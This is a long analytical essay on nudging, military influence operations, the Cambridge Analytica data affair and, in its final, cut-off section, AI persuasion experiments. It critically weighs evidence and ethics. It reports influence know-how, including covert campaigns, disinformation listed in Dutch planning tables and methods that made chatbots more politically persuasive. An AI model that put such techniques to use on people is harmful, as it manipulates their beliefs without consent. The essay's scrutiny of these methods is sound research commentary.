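The idea had already failed once in London. In 2004 David Halpern, an analyst in Tony Blair's Strategy Unit, co-wrote a discussion paper on using psychology to change behaviour. The paper leaked, newspapers attacked it, and Blair's press office distanced itself from it. *How 'nudge' happened* (Mills and Whittle, 2024) argues that politics did more than evidence to improve the idea's reception. The 2008 financial crisis had discredited economic models that assumed rational behaviour, and the Conservatives wanted policies that needed neither new spending nor new laws. According to Thaler, a young adviser left a pile of *Nudge* copies at party headquarters, and David Cameron picked one up.

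In March 2010, two months before the election that made Cameron prime minister, the think tank Institute for Government published *MINDSPACE*, a report for the Cabinet Office. The title is an acronym for a checklist of nine influences on behaviour: messenger, incentives, norms, defaults, salience, priming, affect (emotion), commitments and ego. Civil servants had asked for the report under Labour, so austerity cannot fully explain the government's interest in behavioural methods. Halpern, a co-author, became head of the Behavioural Insights Team, which the new government set up that year. When a House of Lords committee asked in 2011 for examples of successful interventions, it received few substantial answers.

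Nudging still spread internationally. In *Nudging all over the world*, Whitehead, Jones and colleagues (2014) found centrally directed nudge policies in 51 states and at least some trace of nudging in 136. These counts are rough, because they come from a seven-week search that covered the first two pages of Google results for each country. They also found that HIV campaigns in poorer countries had used such methods long before they became popular elsewhere.

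### Defaults and social norms

A default is what happens to people who do nothing. If an employer enrols new staff in the pension scheme unless they object, most stay in, but if staff have to ask to join, many never get round to it. Defaults seem to work because changing one takes some effort, people may read it as advice, and giving up what they already have can feel like a loss.

Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein tested the effect in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003) by asking 161 people online whether they would donate their organs. One group imagined moving to a state where people were donors only if they signed up, and 42% chose to donate. A second group imagined a state where everybody was a donor unless they opted out, and 82% stayed in. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% agreed to donate. The opt-out rule therefore barely raised consent above the level without a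 default, while the opt-in rule nearly halved it.

With about 54 people in each group, the real gap between the two rules could be from 23 to 57 percentage points. The question was also hypothetical. When Johnson and Goldstein compared countries, opt-out rules were associated with only about 16% more actual donations, since a transplant also depends on hospitals and, usually, on relatives.

A *social-norm message* tells people what most others do. It relies on the tendency to conform that Dhami described to GCHQ. *The Behavioralist as Tax Collector* (2017), by Michael Hallsworth and colleagues, reports a trial of reminder letters to about 100,000 British people who were late paying their tax. About a third of those who got the standard letter paid within 23 days. Adding a sentence saying that nine out of ten people pay on time raised that share by 1.3 percentage points, and changing the wording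 to "nine out of ten people in the UK" raised it by 2.1 over the standard letter. A letter that also told readers they were in the very small minority who had not yet paid raised it by 5.1. This last letter resembles the Michigan letter about neighbours' voting, except that it names nobody.

### Counter-extremism, crime and a call for "nudge warfare"

The British Home Office had a unit for changing attitudes and behaviour before *Nudge* came out. The Research, Information and Communications Unit, founded in 2007, tries to make violent extremism less attractive, especially to young Muslims. *The Guardian* reported in May 2016 that much of its work went out through a communications company and community groups. One campaign, Help for Syria, advised people who wanted to give money to refugees. It delivered leaflets to 760,000 homes, and its staff spoke to thousands of students at university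 fairs, without revealing that the government was behind it.

The Home Office said it was proud of supporting groups that challenged extremists. Advice on giving safely to charity may be equally good whoever prints it. But the audience might not have trusted the government, which gave the government a reason to hide its role and might have given the audience a reason to want to know about it. The newspaper's reporting does not show which research, if any, the campaigns drew on.

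The link to behavioural science is clearer in work by Ben Collier and colleagues, who studied how British public bodies combine it with targeted online advertising. In one example, the Home Office aimed fire-safety advertisements at people who had bought candles. In another, the National Crime Agency bought advertisements that appeared when young people searched for services that knock websites offline, warning them that using such services is a crime. During the campaign, attacks stopped growing in Britain but continued to rise in the United States. This is better evidence than exists for most influence operations, though other differences between the two countries might explain the gap.

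In Reaction, a British commentary site, Sophie Campbell urged NATO to adopt its own form of "nudge warfare" against Russian influence. She had an interest in the idea as an audience analyst at Verbalisation, a strategic communications consultancy. Her evidence that nudges work was a letter that raised tax repayments by 15%. That percentage may make the effect sound larger than it was, since the 5.1-point increase in Hallsworth's trial was also a rise of about 15%. Campbell does not explain why Russians would respond to a message from NATO as British taxpayers respond to one from their own tax office.

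She also praises *Not Another Brother*, an unbranded anti-radicalisation film that a sister company of Verbalisation made in the style of Islamic State's videos. She writes that it reached more than half a billion people, and that many of them did not at first realise it was a counter-terrorism film. She gives no figure for how many potential recruits it put off.

### The Dutch army's papers

In the clearest military use of this research, the Royal Netherlands Army commissioned a project on influencing human behaviour. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a think tank, published a series of papers for the project in 2023. It had published an overview of influence techniques, *Weapons of Mass Influence*, in 2022. TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, contributed the paper with the most psychology.

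In *Behavioural influence interventions in the information environment*, Korteling, Cadet and Hof (2023) argue that armed forces can exploit *cognitive biases*, systematic tendencies that lead people's judgement away from logic and probability. They trace these biases to the wiring of the brain and to human evolution. They draw on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky for anchoring (the first figure people hear pulls their later estimates towards it), framing, and the finding that losses weigh more heavily than equal gains, and on Robert Cialdini for the tendencies to return favours, follow the crowd and obey people with authority. They also cite research on using evolved biases to make people behave in greener ways. Korteling co-wrote an article on cognitive bias and sustainable decisions in the same year, so he was doing both civilian and military research.

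Some of the borrowed material had military origins. Korteling and colleagues cite a 1954 collection that Schramm assembled for American propaganda staff, and a book from Hovland's programme at Yale. Their 120 footnotes include two works on the ethics of nudging but not *Nudge* itself. The Dutch paper and the British tax letters both seem to draw on Kahneman and Tversky's work, rather than one deriving from the other.

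Korteling and colleagues propose turning the findings into a tool for planners, which could range from a checklist to an AI program that gives advice and predicts results. A planner would specify the goal, source, audience, message, medium and technology of each intervention. They say such planning needs thorough audience analysis, which they mostly do not cover, and that too little is still known about how to measure effects.

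In their discussion, Korteling and colleagues reject disinformation as contrary to the principles of democracy. Yet their tables of usable principles include spreading disinformation among opposing groups to worsen the disputes between them. One table lists, among the desired effects, making strict authoritarian measures against a country's own population seem legitimate. Some entries may only describe what other governments do, but Korteling and colleagues do not say which are advice and which are warnings.

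Their military examples do not show that the techniques work. They suggest, for instance, that beards may have helped Dutch soldiers get on with Afghans, but they give no measurements. They also explain that a quieter period will often follow a run of terrorist attacks purely by chance, so a measure a government takes at the worst moment will look effective. They present this as something a government could exploit, but it is also a good reason to doubt many reports of successful influence operations.

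The army funded the paper without endorsing it, and no published document shows that a Dutch unit has used it in an operation. A companion paper, *Start with the End* (Jasper, Puttonen and colleagues, 2023), may be more useful to the army. The paper, a collaboration with economists at Erasmus University Rotterdam, reports that most influence operations do not measure their effects, and sets out civilian methods for doing so. It also notes that NATO's main doctrine now includes a "behaviour-centric approach", roughly what Tatham had campaigned for.

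### The limits the Dutch series raises

*Balancing act* (Jasper, Lokhorst and Rademaker, 2023) examines the law and ethics of influence operations, using interviews with military practitioners from five countries and an expert workshop. One difficulty is that international law mostly distinguishes war from peace, while many of these operations fall in between.

Even in war, the usual principles are hard to apply to influence. Soldiers must distinguish combatants from civilians, but a message meant to turn people against a leader has to reach the civilians around him. The harm must be proportionate to the military gain, and although influence seems mild because words do not kill, nobody can be sure what a crowd will do after hearing that its leaders are corrupt. Soldiers must also use no more force than they need, which favours influence over bombing. Against this, Jasper and colleagues cite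 Kant's rule against using people merely as a means, which on one reading requires their actual consent. The targets of an influence operation usually do not know about it, so they cannot give that consent.

Data protection was the practical obstacle that came up most often. The European Union's privacy regulation allows exceptions for defence, but the Dutch law that implements it does not apply them to military operations. This makes it difficult for the army to collect data on a population before a mission. Jasper and colleagues regard this as a problem for the army, but the law also protects people from the army's data collection. In 2020, during the pandemic, a Dutch army centre gathered information about people in the Netherlands, and the defence minister stopped the work after the newspaper *NRC* exposed it. Canadian units also gathered information about people in Canada during the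 pandemic.

### How large the effects are

Nudges have much larger effects in published trials than in government trials. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared published trials with all 126 suitable trials by two American nudge units. Those 126 trials covered 23 million people. One unit served federal agencies and the other, an offshoot of the British team, mostly served cities.

| | Trials in academic journals | Trials by nudge units |
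|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 26 | 126 |
| Typical number of people given each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Behaviour without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average effect (percentage points) | 8.7 | 1.4 |

Much of the gap comes from *publication bias*, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish successes but not failures. Suppose a nudge raises the rate of some behaviour from 26% by 1.4 percentage points. In a trial with 484 people in each group, chance differences are so large that only a measured increase of about 5.5 points or more would be statistically significant. If only significant results are published, every published success will be at least about four times the true effect. With 10,006 people in each group and the nudge units' lower starting rate, an increase of about 1 point is enough to be significant.

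DellaVigna and Linos found signs of publication bias. Among the published papers, more than four times as many had a best result just above the threshold for significance as just below it. They estimated that researchers publish only about one in ten trials that lack a significant result. The first version of their study, from 2020, found that publication bias could explain the whole gap. In the 2022 version, they attributed about 70% of it to publication bias and most of the rest to differences between the nudges, since academics more often delivered theirs in person.

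A similar dispute followed a larger review. *The effectiveness of nudging*, by Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. This puts the average person who gets a nudge ahead of about 67% of those who do not, compared with 50% if nudges had no effect. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, by Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how likely disappointing results are to be published and checks whether small studies report larger effects than big ones. The average fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14.

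Their title slightly overstates their results. The corrected data for all nudges together fit an average effect of zero about as well as a small positive one. The evidence was clearly against an average effect for both information nudges, which include social-norm messages, and reminders and similar help. It was inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults. Effects also varied a great deal, so some nudges may work well even if the average effect is zero.

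Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They were pessimistic about nudges in general but named defaults as one of the few exceptions. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* puts the effect of defaults at 0.58, though from only 14 results and with a range of 0.17 to 1.00. According to The Conversation, critics also called for the retraction of the original review because it seemed to include studies with faked data.

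The two corrections are closer than their titles suggest. A rise of 1.4 percentage points from 17.2% is about 0.04 or 0.05 standard deviations, depending on the conversion, which is close to Maier and colleagues' corrected average. A tax office that writes to millions of people anyway can still benefit from such an effect, because changing a sentence costs almost nothing.

### What a military planner could expect

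Judging by the nudge units' record, a nudge that reaches 10,000 people might change the behaviour of 140 of them, far fewer than the 870 that results in the journals would suggest. When DellaVigna and Linos asked forecasters to predict the units' record, most guessed too high, though people who worked on nudges professionally came close. The units were American agencies writing to people in their own country about matters such as savings plans and vaccinations, so a foreign army will probably find a less receptive audience.

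It would also struggle to tell whether it had succeeded. To detect an effect of 1.4 percentage points reliably, a trial needs about 12,000 people in each group, and few armies can arrange that in a war. If staff rely on a single striking study instead, they should assume that the true effect is smaller. *Rejoinder*, a reply by Maier's group on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, shows how to make this adjustment for a study of a reminder. It combines the study's result with the average for similar nudges and estimates an effect of 0.07 standard deviations, give or take 0.11.

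Defaults are the nudge with the best evidence, but they are also the hardest for an outside army to use, because whoever sets a default has to control the form. NATO, for example, does not design Russia's conscription papers. An army can more easily send messages about what other people are doing, but the evidence for these is weaker. *Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action* reports an effect of only about 0.08 standard deviations for comparisons with others, even though people mostly heard from their energy supplier or a researcher rather than a foreign army.

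*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, adds that a nudge's effect depends on whether people already want the option it promotes. A leaflet explaining how to surrender might therefore help a soldier who wants to go home, but probably won't persuade a loyal one.

None of this proves that the Dutch techniques would fail. Many of them, such as false alarms that teach a sentry to ignore real ones, are old military tricks rather than nudges, and the reviews did not test them. Some of the underlying psychology is also solid. When 36 research groups repeated 13 well-known experiments in a project published in 2014, anchoring was stronger than in the original study, while two effects of subtle cues, or "priming", did not appear. But the anchoring experiments asked people to guess things like the height of Mount Everest, whereas a commander deciding where to send his tanks has more at stake and a staff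 to check his guesses.

A small effect might still be enough if an operation needs to influence only a few people. One extra deserter who brings his unit's codes with him could be worth more than a thousand people who pay their taxes on time. A planner cannot work out from the published averages how likely such a desertion is.

### Whether the defence of nudging survives abroad

Thaler and Sunstein expected people to be suspicious of nudges. They proposed that a government should use only nudges it would be willing to defend in public to its own citizens. They also wanted nudges to be easy to refuse and to leave people better off by their own judgement. Voters can also remove the government if they dislike the results.

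Korteling and colleagues borrow part of this defence. They write that people who are nudged remain free to choose, and that a democracy may effectively pursue the goals it has chosen. They add that advertisers use the same psychology for less worthy ends, and that using information instead of bombs may prevent bloodshed.

Covert use plainly fails the condition of openness. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, nudges seem to work equally well whether or not people know about them, so an operator might argue that secrecy is a detail. But an army usually wants to hide who is speaking. A tax letter works with the tax office's name at the top, but a message urging Russians to distrust their officers would probably be less effective if it carried NATO's name.

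Not all the Dutch techniques are mild, either. An employee who dislikes the pension default can fill in a form to opt out, but someone who believes a false rumour that the road out of town is mined has no such remedy. The pension scheme is also supposed to benefit the employee, whereas Korteling and colleagues define their methods as serving the sender's objectives.

Foreigners also cannot vote out the government that is influencing them. Jasper and colleagues suggest a rough test, that an operation abroad can count as ethical if the domestic public accepts it. But the public cannot judge an operation it has not heard of, and it might accept a great deal that is done to strangers. A parliament could set general rules for covert influence and have a committee inspect the operations in secret, as some do for spying. That would make the army answerable to parliament, though not to the people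 it influences.

Even this limited control can fail. In one of the workshop's invented cases, a parliament will vote in a month on sending a brigade to the Balkans, and the brigade will leave immediately after the vote. Its planners want to start influencing the local population two weeks before it leaves, and therefore before parliament has voted. The participants agreed that this was desirable for the operation but disagreed about whether it was legal. Jasper and colleagues discuss the case as a question of privacy, but it equally raises the question of whether parliament's consent matters.

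The argument about bloodshed is stronger, at least in war. A soldier who surrenders because of a misleading leaflet is better off than one who dies under shellfire, and he would probably agree. In peacetime the target doesn't face that danger, and the realistic alternative to a covert message is an open one or none at all.

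## Personality prediction and Cambridge Analytica, 2013 to 2023

*Microtargeting* means sending different messages to different people based on data about each of them, whereas a tax office that uses nudges sends much the same letter to everybody. The most notorious seller of microtargeting was Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that grew out of SCL, the company that sold target audience analysis to armed forces. Cambridge Analytica offered to profile the personalities of American voters, partly from what they liked on Facebook. Psychologists at the University of Cambridge had published a way to predict personality from Facebook likes in 2013.

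### Five traits and a Facebook quiz

Many psychologists describe personality using five traits: openness to new experiences, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, or OCEAN for short. In this *five-factor model*, each trait is a scale on which most people fall near the middle. Researchers usually measure the traits with a questionnaire that asks people how well statements such as "I am the life of the party" describe them.

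In 2007 David Stillwell, who had just finished a psychology degree, put a questionnaire of this kind on Facebook as an app called myPersonality. He meant to share it with his 50 friends on the site. According to *myPersonality Project website* (Stillwell and Kosinski, 2015), thousands of people were soon taking it every day, and six million had taken it by the time he closed it in 2012. Users got their scores, and about 40% of them also agreed to donate data from their Facebook profiles to research. The app collected no data from their friends' profiles. Researchers now had test scores and online behaviour for the same people, and for more of them than any laboratory could recruit.

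### From Likes to traits

Facebook users can press a "Like" button to show approval of a page about, say, a band or a brand. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used the Likes of 58,466 American volunteers to predict their traits, in four steps:

1. They drew up a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 things that people had liked. A cell contained 1 if the person had liked the thing and 0 otherwise. About 99.7% of the cells contained 0.
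2. They shrank the table with a standard technique called *singular value decomposition*, which looks for Likes that tend to occur together. Each person's row of 55,814 cells became 100 numbers, called components. People who like several science-fiction series, for example, might all score high on the same component.
3. They used regression to find the weight to give each component. For age, the formula was age = α + β₁C₁ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀, where the Cs are a person's components and the computer chooses α and the βs to fit the data. For yes-or-no traits they used a version of regression that gives a probability.
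4. They fitted the formula on nine-tenths of the people and tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every tenth had served as the test.

The second step matters because the original table had almost as many columns as rows. A regression with that many weights can fit nearly any pattern, including accidental ones that won't recur in new people.

| Trait | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Black or white | 95% |
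| Male or female | 93% |
| Gay or straight (men) | 88% |
| Democrat or Republican | 85% |
| Parents separated or together until the user was 21 | 60% |
| Age | 0.75 |
| Openness | 0.43 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 |
| Conscientiousness, agreeableness, neuroticism | 0.30 at most |

The 85% figure means that if someone picks one Democrat and one Republican at random, the model correctly identifies which is which 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Labelling one person is harder, especially when the trait is rare. About 4.3% of the men in the sample counted as gay. A cut-off that classified 80% of gay men and 80% of straight men correctly, roughly what the 88% figure allows, would label 34 gay men and 191 straight men as gay in every thousand men.

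The decimals in the table are correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation in extraversion. Someone using such predictions to guess whether people were more or less extraverted than average would be right about 63% of the time. The model did little better on openness, yet Kosinski and colleagues called Likes roughly as informative about that trait as the personality test itself, because people who took the test twice got scores that correlated at only 0.50. That comparison reflects the low reliability of their short questionnaire, which had 20 questions for all five traits, as much as the accuracy of the predictions. Later work has improved little on these results. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a review of many studies that found average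 correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion.

The paper became famous for how innocent its clues looked. Liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model mostly relied on Likes for pages such as Britney Spears's. Kosinski and colleagues warned that companies and governments could apply the method to large numbers of people "without obtaining their individual consent and without them noticing". Stillwell and Kosinski say that Facebook's staff reviewed the paper, and that the company made Likes private by default soon afterwards.

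### How SCL got its data

The fullest official account of what followed is the December 2019 *Complaint* by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. It sets out allegations against Alexander Nix, who ran Cambridge Analytica, and Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge psychologist who studied kindness and well-being and had worked with Facebook on research. According to the FTC, SCL and Cambridge Analytica learned of the Cambridge research in late 2013 or early 2014, then approached Kogan and academics at the university's Psychometrics Centre, where Stillwell and Kosinski worked.

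The academics disagree about what happened next. In *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* (2018), Kogan told the British Parliament that SCL wanted to buy the myPersonality data. Stillwell considered this for a few months and refused, because he had told users that the data was for academic purposes. Kogan says that he, Stillwell and Kosinski then offered to make the predictions for SCL themselves, and that SCL dropped the other two when they asked for $500,000. Stillwell and Kosinski say that they turned Kogan down and that SCL never had access to their data, algorithms or expertise. The University of Cambridge Psychometrics Centre's *Statement on politics* also denies any collaboration. All of them had reputations to protect, but they agree that Stillwell did not sell the data. Kogan had a copy of some of it for academic projects in 2013 and 2014. He assured the university that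 he had deleted it and had never used it for SCL.

SCL therefore needed new data quickly. Facebook had let apps collect information about their users' friends as well as the users themselves. In April 2014 it announced that new apps could no longer do this, but gave existing apps another year. Kogan's laboratory already had an app. He set up a company, Global Science Research, on 29 May and signed a contract with SCL six days later.

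Over the summer, a survey firm paid Americans three or four dollars each to answer questions about their personality and politics and to log in to Facebook through Kogan's app. At first, half of them refused to log in. The app then displayed a statement that it would not download their names or "any other identifiable information", although it recorded each account's Facebook ID number. Kogan used the participants' answers and Likes to fit a model and applied it to their friends, who had not answered any questions. He and SCL matched the results to voter records by name, date of birth and location.

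Press accounts often describe this as a personality quiz called "thisisyourdigitallife", a name regulators have also used. Kogan says that he turned the app into a quiz and gave it that name only after he finished collecting the data for SCL, and that just a few hundred people used the quiz. If so, the participants were paid survey-takers, half of whom had been suspicious at first, rather than people taking a quiz for fun.

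Some 300,000 people used the app. Facebook estimated that the app collected data on as many as 87 million people, most of them friends of users. SCL eventually received data on about 30 million American voters, about a third of the widely cited 87 million figure. Kogan says SCL paid about $800,000 for the survey and £230,000 for a second batch of data in 2015.

### The method, the man and the data

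The FTC describes Kogan's process as "inspired by" the Cambridge research. SCL thus got an idea from the published paper and a reason to think it would work, but little technique that was not already in textbooks. Earlier researchers had predicted personality from people's websites, music collections and Facebook profiles.

Kogan had some experience with Facebook data, but the FTC thought his old app was what made him such an appealing partner. Without an older app, even a more gifted psychologist would have been no use to SCL, because a new app could have collected data only from the people who logged in. SCL would have had data on a few hundred thousand survey-takers instead of 30 million voters.

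If Kosinski and colleagues had not published, SCL might never have come to Cambridge, or it might have found the idea in the earlier studies. Facebook could have prevented the collection more reliably by ending access to friends' data a year sooner. Keeping the paper secret would also have removed one reason for Facebook to hide Likes from strangers, if Stillwell and Kosinski are right that the paper helped persuade it to do so.

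Strangers could probably have obtained the myPersonality data for free while Stillwell was refusing to sell it. He and Kosinski shared the data, with names removed, with other scholars. More than 280 people from nearly 150 institutions had registered for access, according to SC Media's *Intimate data from 3 million Facebook myPersonality app users left exposed*. In May 2018 *New Scientist* revealed that a working username and password for the data had been on GitHub, a public site for sharing computer code, for about four years. A lecturer had given them to students for a course project. The Daily Dot reported that the exposed files held 22 million status updates and the test details of 4.3 million people. Removing names offers limited protection when the files include a person's age, relationship status and own words.

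According to Newsweek, it was nearly impossible to trace who had used the login, so it is unclear whether any influence operator noticed it and downloaded the data. Stillwell and Kosinski closed the account when they learned of the incident, which they say was the only one of its kind in nine years. They had already stopped sharing the data in April, citing the burden of administering it. Facebook banned the app that August, six years after the app had closed. According to Fortune (2018), Facebook said the app's creators had refused to cooperate with an audit, which Stillwell disputed.

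Stillwell and Kosinski also insist that they never shared anyone's data for a commercial purpose. The Daily Dot reported that they had been involved with a company that sold an advertising tool based on the data. Both statements can be true, because a company can sell predictions, which SCL also wanted, without sharing the data.

### What the Information Commissioner found

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, began investigating the political use of personal data in 2017. In its 2018 reports, the ICO established how the app had gathered data on users' friends and how carelessly SCL kept its records. It fined Facebook £500,000 that year, and the company paid in 2019 after dropping its appeal. The FTC ruled in December 2019 that Cambridge Analytica, by then bankrupt, had deceived the app's users, as the law firm Hunton reported.

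The ICO examined 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. In its final letter to Parliament in October 2020, it reported that SCL had done most of its data science with free, widely used software libraries (ICO, 2020). SCL's analysts tried various ready-made models and kept whichever predicted best. The ICO saw no sign that the company had technology of its own.

SCL claimed in its marketing to have "over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans", which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. The largest item in a list of SCL's data from 2015 is a commercial file with 3,000 data points on each of 100 million people. The personality data had 10 data points on each of 30 million people. Staff doubted the accuracy of the company's predictions and worried about what its leaders were telling the public.

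The ICO suspected that some of Kogan's data was used in the 2016 presidential election, but could not determine whether any particular part of a campaign had used it. It concluded that SCL could not have used the data in Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, because Kogan had supplied data on American voters.

Using off-the-shelf software is weak evidence that a method fails, since many excellent forecasts are made with free libraries. More damagingly, the ICO said the models were probably much less accurate for people whose data SCL had not used to build them. Kogan went further, telling Parliament that his scores were right on all five traits for about 1% of people and wrong on all five for about 6%. He said they were more accurate than random guessing but less accurate than assuming that everybody was average.

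That last claim is compatible with the published correlations, because predictions can contain some information and still have a larger average error than predicting the average for everybody. Suppose people's real scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the predictions have the same average and spread, and the two correlate at r. The average squared error of the predictions is then 2 − 2r. With a correlation of 0.4, that error is 1.2, whereas predicting 0 for everybody gives an error of 1. An analyst can fix this by moving every prediction closer to the average, and even without that correction the scores rank people better than chance. Kogan had an obvious interest in making his work sound useless, as Nix had in making it sound powerful, but Kogan's account is closer to what one would expect from the 2013 paper.

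A hypothetical example illustrates how much a campaign could gain by predicting personality with 63% accuracy. The campaign shows each of a million voters an advertisement designed for either extraverts or introverts. Compared with an ordinary advertisement, one that matches the voter's personality wins over an extra 1% of the people who see it, and one that doesn't match puts off 1%. If the campaign knew every voter's personality, it would gain 10,000 votes. With 63% accuracy, it would gain 6,300 and lose 3,700, for a net gain of 2,600.

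### Whether matching messages to personality works

The best-known evidence that targeting people by personality can persuade them comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, including Stillwell. They ran three advertising campaigns on Facebook, which together reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers choose people by their Likes but not by their personality. In the myPersonality data, people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverts, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverts.

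The first experiment tested advertisements for a British beauty retailer on women. Some advertisements were written for extraverts and others for introverts, and both audiences saw each kind. Women who saw an advertisement that matched their supposed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something, but no more likely to click. Purchases were very rare, at about 151 per million people with matching advertisements and 98 per million without. Matching therefore produced about one extra sale for every 19,000 people reached. It might still appeal to a retailer, because each sale cost about £8 in advertising with a match and between £10 and £16 without.

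The second experiment advertised a crossword app to people high or low in openness. Matching the ad to their personality raised installations by about 30%, with almost all of the gain among people low in openness. The third advertised a puzzle game to players of similar games, who tended to be introverts. A calm message ("Phew! Hard day?") did about 15% better than the company's usual "Ready? FIRE!" Matz and colleagues did further analysis to argue that the calm message was not simply better, but they did not test the two messages on a separate audience of extraverts, so this experiment is weaker evidence for matching than the other two.

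A more serious problem with all three is that Facebook decided who saw which advertisement. An advertiser chooses an audience, and the platform's software then picks the people in it who seem likely to respond to that advertisement. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024), by a co-author of the paper it announces, explains that this makes it impossible to separate the effect of an advertisement from the effect of the software's choices.

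In the beauty experiment, for instance, the software might have shown the extravert advertisement to keen shoppers among the extraverts without doing the same for the introvert advertisement. The matched group would then have bought more even if personality made no difference to how anyone reacted. Showing both kinds of advertisement to both audiences rules out a better advertisement or a richer audience as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out this selection by the software. Matz and colleagues adjusted for age, but they could not adjust for everything Facebook knew. In the crossword experiment, the advertisement for open-minded people reached 29,277 people in the matching audience and only 8,926 in the other, so delivery was uneven, though that alone does not show that it was biased.

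Whether the results came from the psychology or from Facebook's software matters a great deal for judging how dangerous the research is, because anyone with a credit card can use the software. Kogan told Parliament that Facebook's own tools were far more effective than his scores for targeting people by personality, and the objection to Matz and colleagues tends to support him on this point.

Selling mascara is also easier than changing a vote. Cambridge Analytica worked for both Ted Cruz and Donald Trump in the 2016 election. Cruz lost the Republican nomination to Trump, who then won the presidency, so the results don't show whether the firm helped either candidate.

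*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) drew on 1,552 political advertisements that Facebook had shown to British users between 2019 and 2021. A language model estimated how well each advertisement would appeal to people high or low in openness. In a pilot with 565 people, everyone saw five advertisements that matched their personality and five that did not, and half of the participants got a pop-up warning about microtargeting before the matching ones. The warning made no significant difference. The main studies likewise found that matching advertisements kept their advantage when people had been warned. These results support the idea that personality affects how persuasive a political advertisement is to people taking part in a study, but they do not measure votes.

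*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) examines something closer to what critics accused Cambridge Analytica of doing. It concludes that online advertisements meant to discourage chosen groups from voting probably did deter some people. It notes that earlier studies of social media often found no average effect, but argues that averages can hide effects on particular groups. In one large field experiment, an advertising campaign had no average effect on turnout but did seem to affect some groups.

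That argument is reasonable, but testing many groups gives researchers many chances to find an effect that doesn't exist. If an advertisement has no effect on anyone and a researcher tests 20 separate groups at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%. Even a real effect on a group would not justify using personality scores, because campaigns can choose people by age, address or the issues they care about, and American voter files contain much of the data they need for this.

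### Lessons for the Australian military

After the scandal, Webb, Dowling and Farina (2021) wrote a case study of Cambridge Analytica for Australia's Department of Defence, in the report *Understanding Mass Influence*. The report's purpose was to find out what makes an organisation good at influence operations, and what Australia could learn from this as it developed its own capacity for information warfare. The University of Adelaide led the work, with help from four other universities. The report is dated July 2021 but seems to have become public only in 2023.

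The department chose the themes, which included persuasive technology and the firm's governance and ethics. Webb and colleagues concluded that Cambridge Analytica's main strength was its skill at finding and exploiting gaps in regulation, and that its main weakness was a lack of legitimacy, which meant it could not last in a liberal democracy. They advised organisations that run influence operations to have simple, transparent structures and to keep important work in-house, which is similar to ordinary corporate governance advice.

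The study is good evidence that a military wanted to learn from the firm, but it does not show that Australian forces used any of the firm's methods. It also could not settle how well those methods had worked. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that reliable public information about the firm's operations was scarce, and they tried to compensate by finding more than one source for each key finding. But several of their sources depend on one witness, Christopher Wylie, the former employee who exposed the firm. These include his book, his testimony to Parliament and newspaper stories based on his account.

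## What AI persuasion studies found and what they hand to others, 2023 to 2026

Cambridge Analytica could at best choose which advertisement a voter saw, but a chatbot can also respond when the voter disagrees. Researchers have tested how well this works in studies with tens of thousands of paid volunteers, and influence operators can read the results as easily as regulators can.

The simplest trials test single messages written by a model. In a conversation trial, each participant exchanges messages with a chatbot instructed to change their mind. Other tests use no human participants. One model plays the persuader, another plays the person, and often a third judges the result. These simulations are cheap, and they let researchers test subjects too dangerous to try on people, such as recruitment to a terrorist group. But a simulated person may not react as a real one would.

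### The levers study

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, reports the largest set of conversation trials. Researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. The figures below are points on a 0-to-100 scale of agreement, not percentages of people who changed sides.

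According to the version that *Science* accepted, a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message by the same model. The team then varied four factors, which they call levers, that might make a chatbot more persuasive.

Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. The pattern was clear among open models that the team had prepared for conversation in the same way, but not among commercial ones. Two versions of GPT-4o of roughly the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the team would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed.

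**Post-training** is any further training after a model's initial training on a large amount of text. The team first trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, which made no detectable difference. They then used 56,283 conversations to train a "reward model", which predicts how far a reply will change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to the open models, which had started at 7.3. One open model, small enough to run on a laptop, became about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points.

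**Prompting.** Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and those told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two techniques that human campaigners use, listening at length before arguing and appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. The team points out that these techniques may suit people better than machines.

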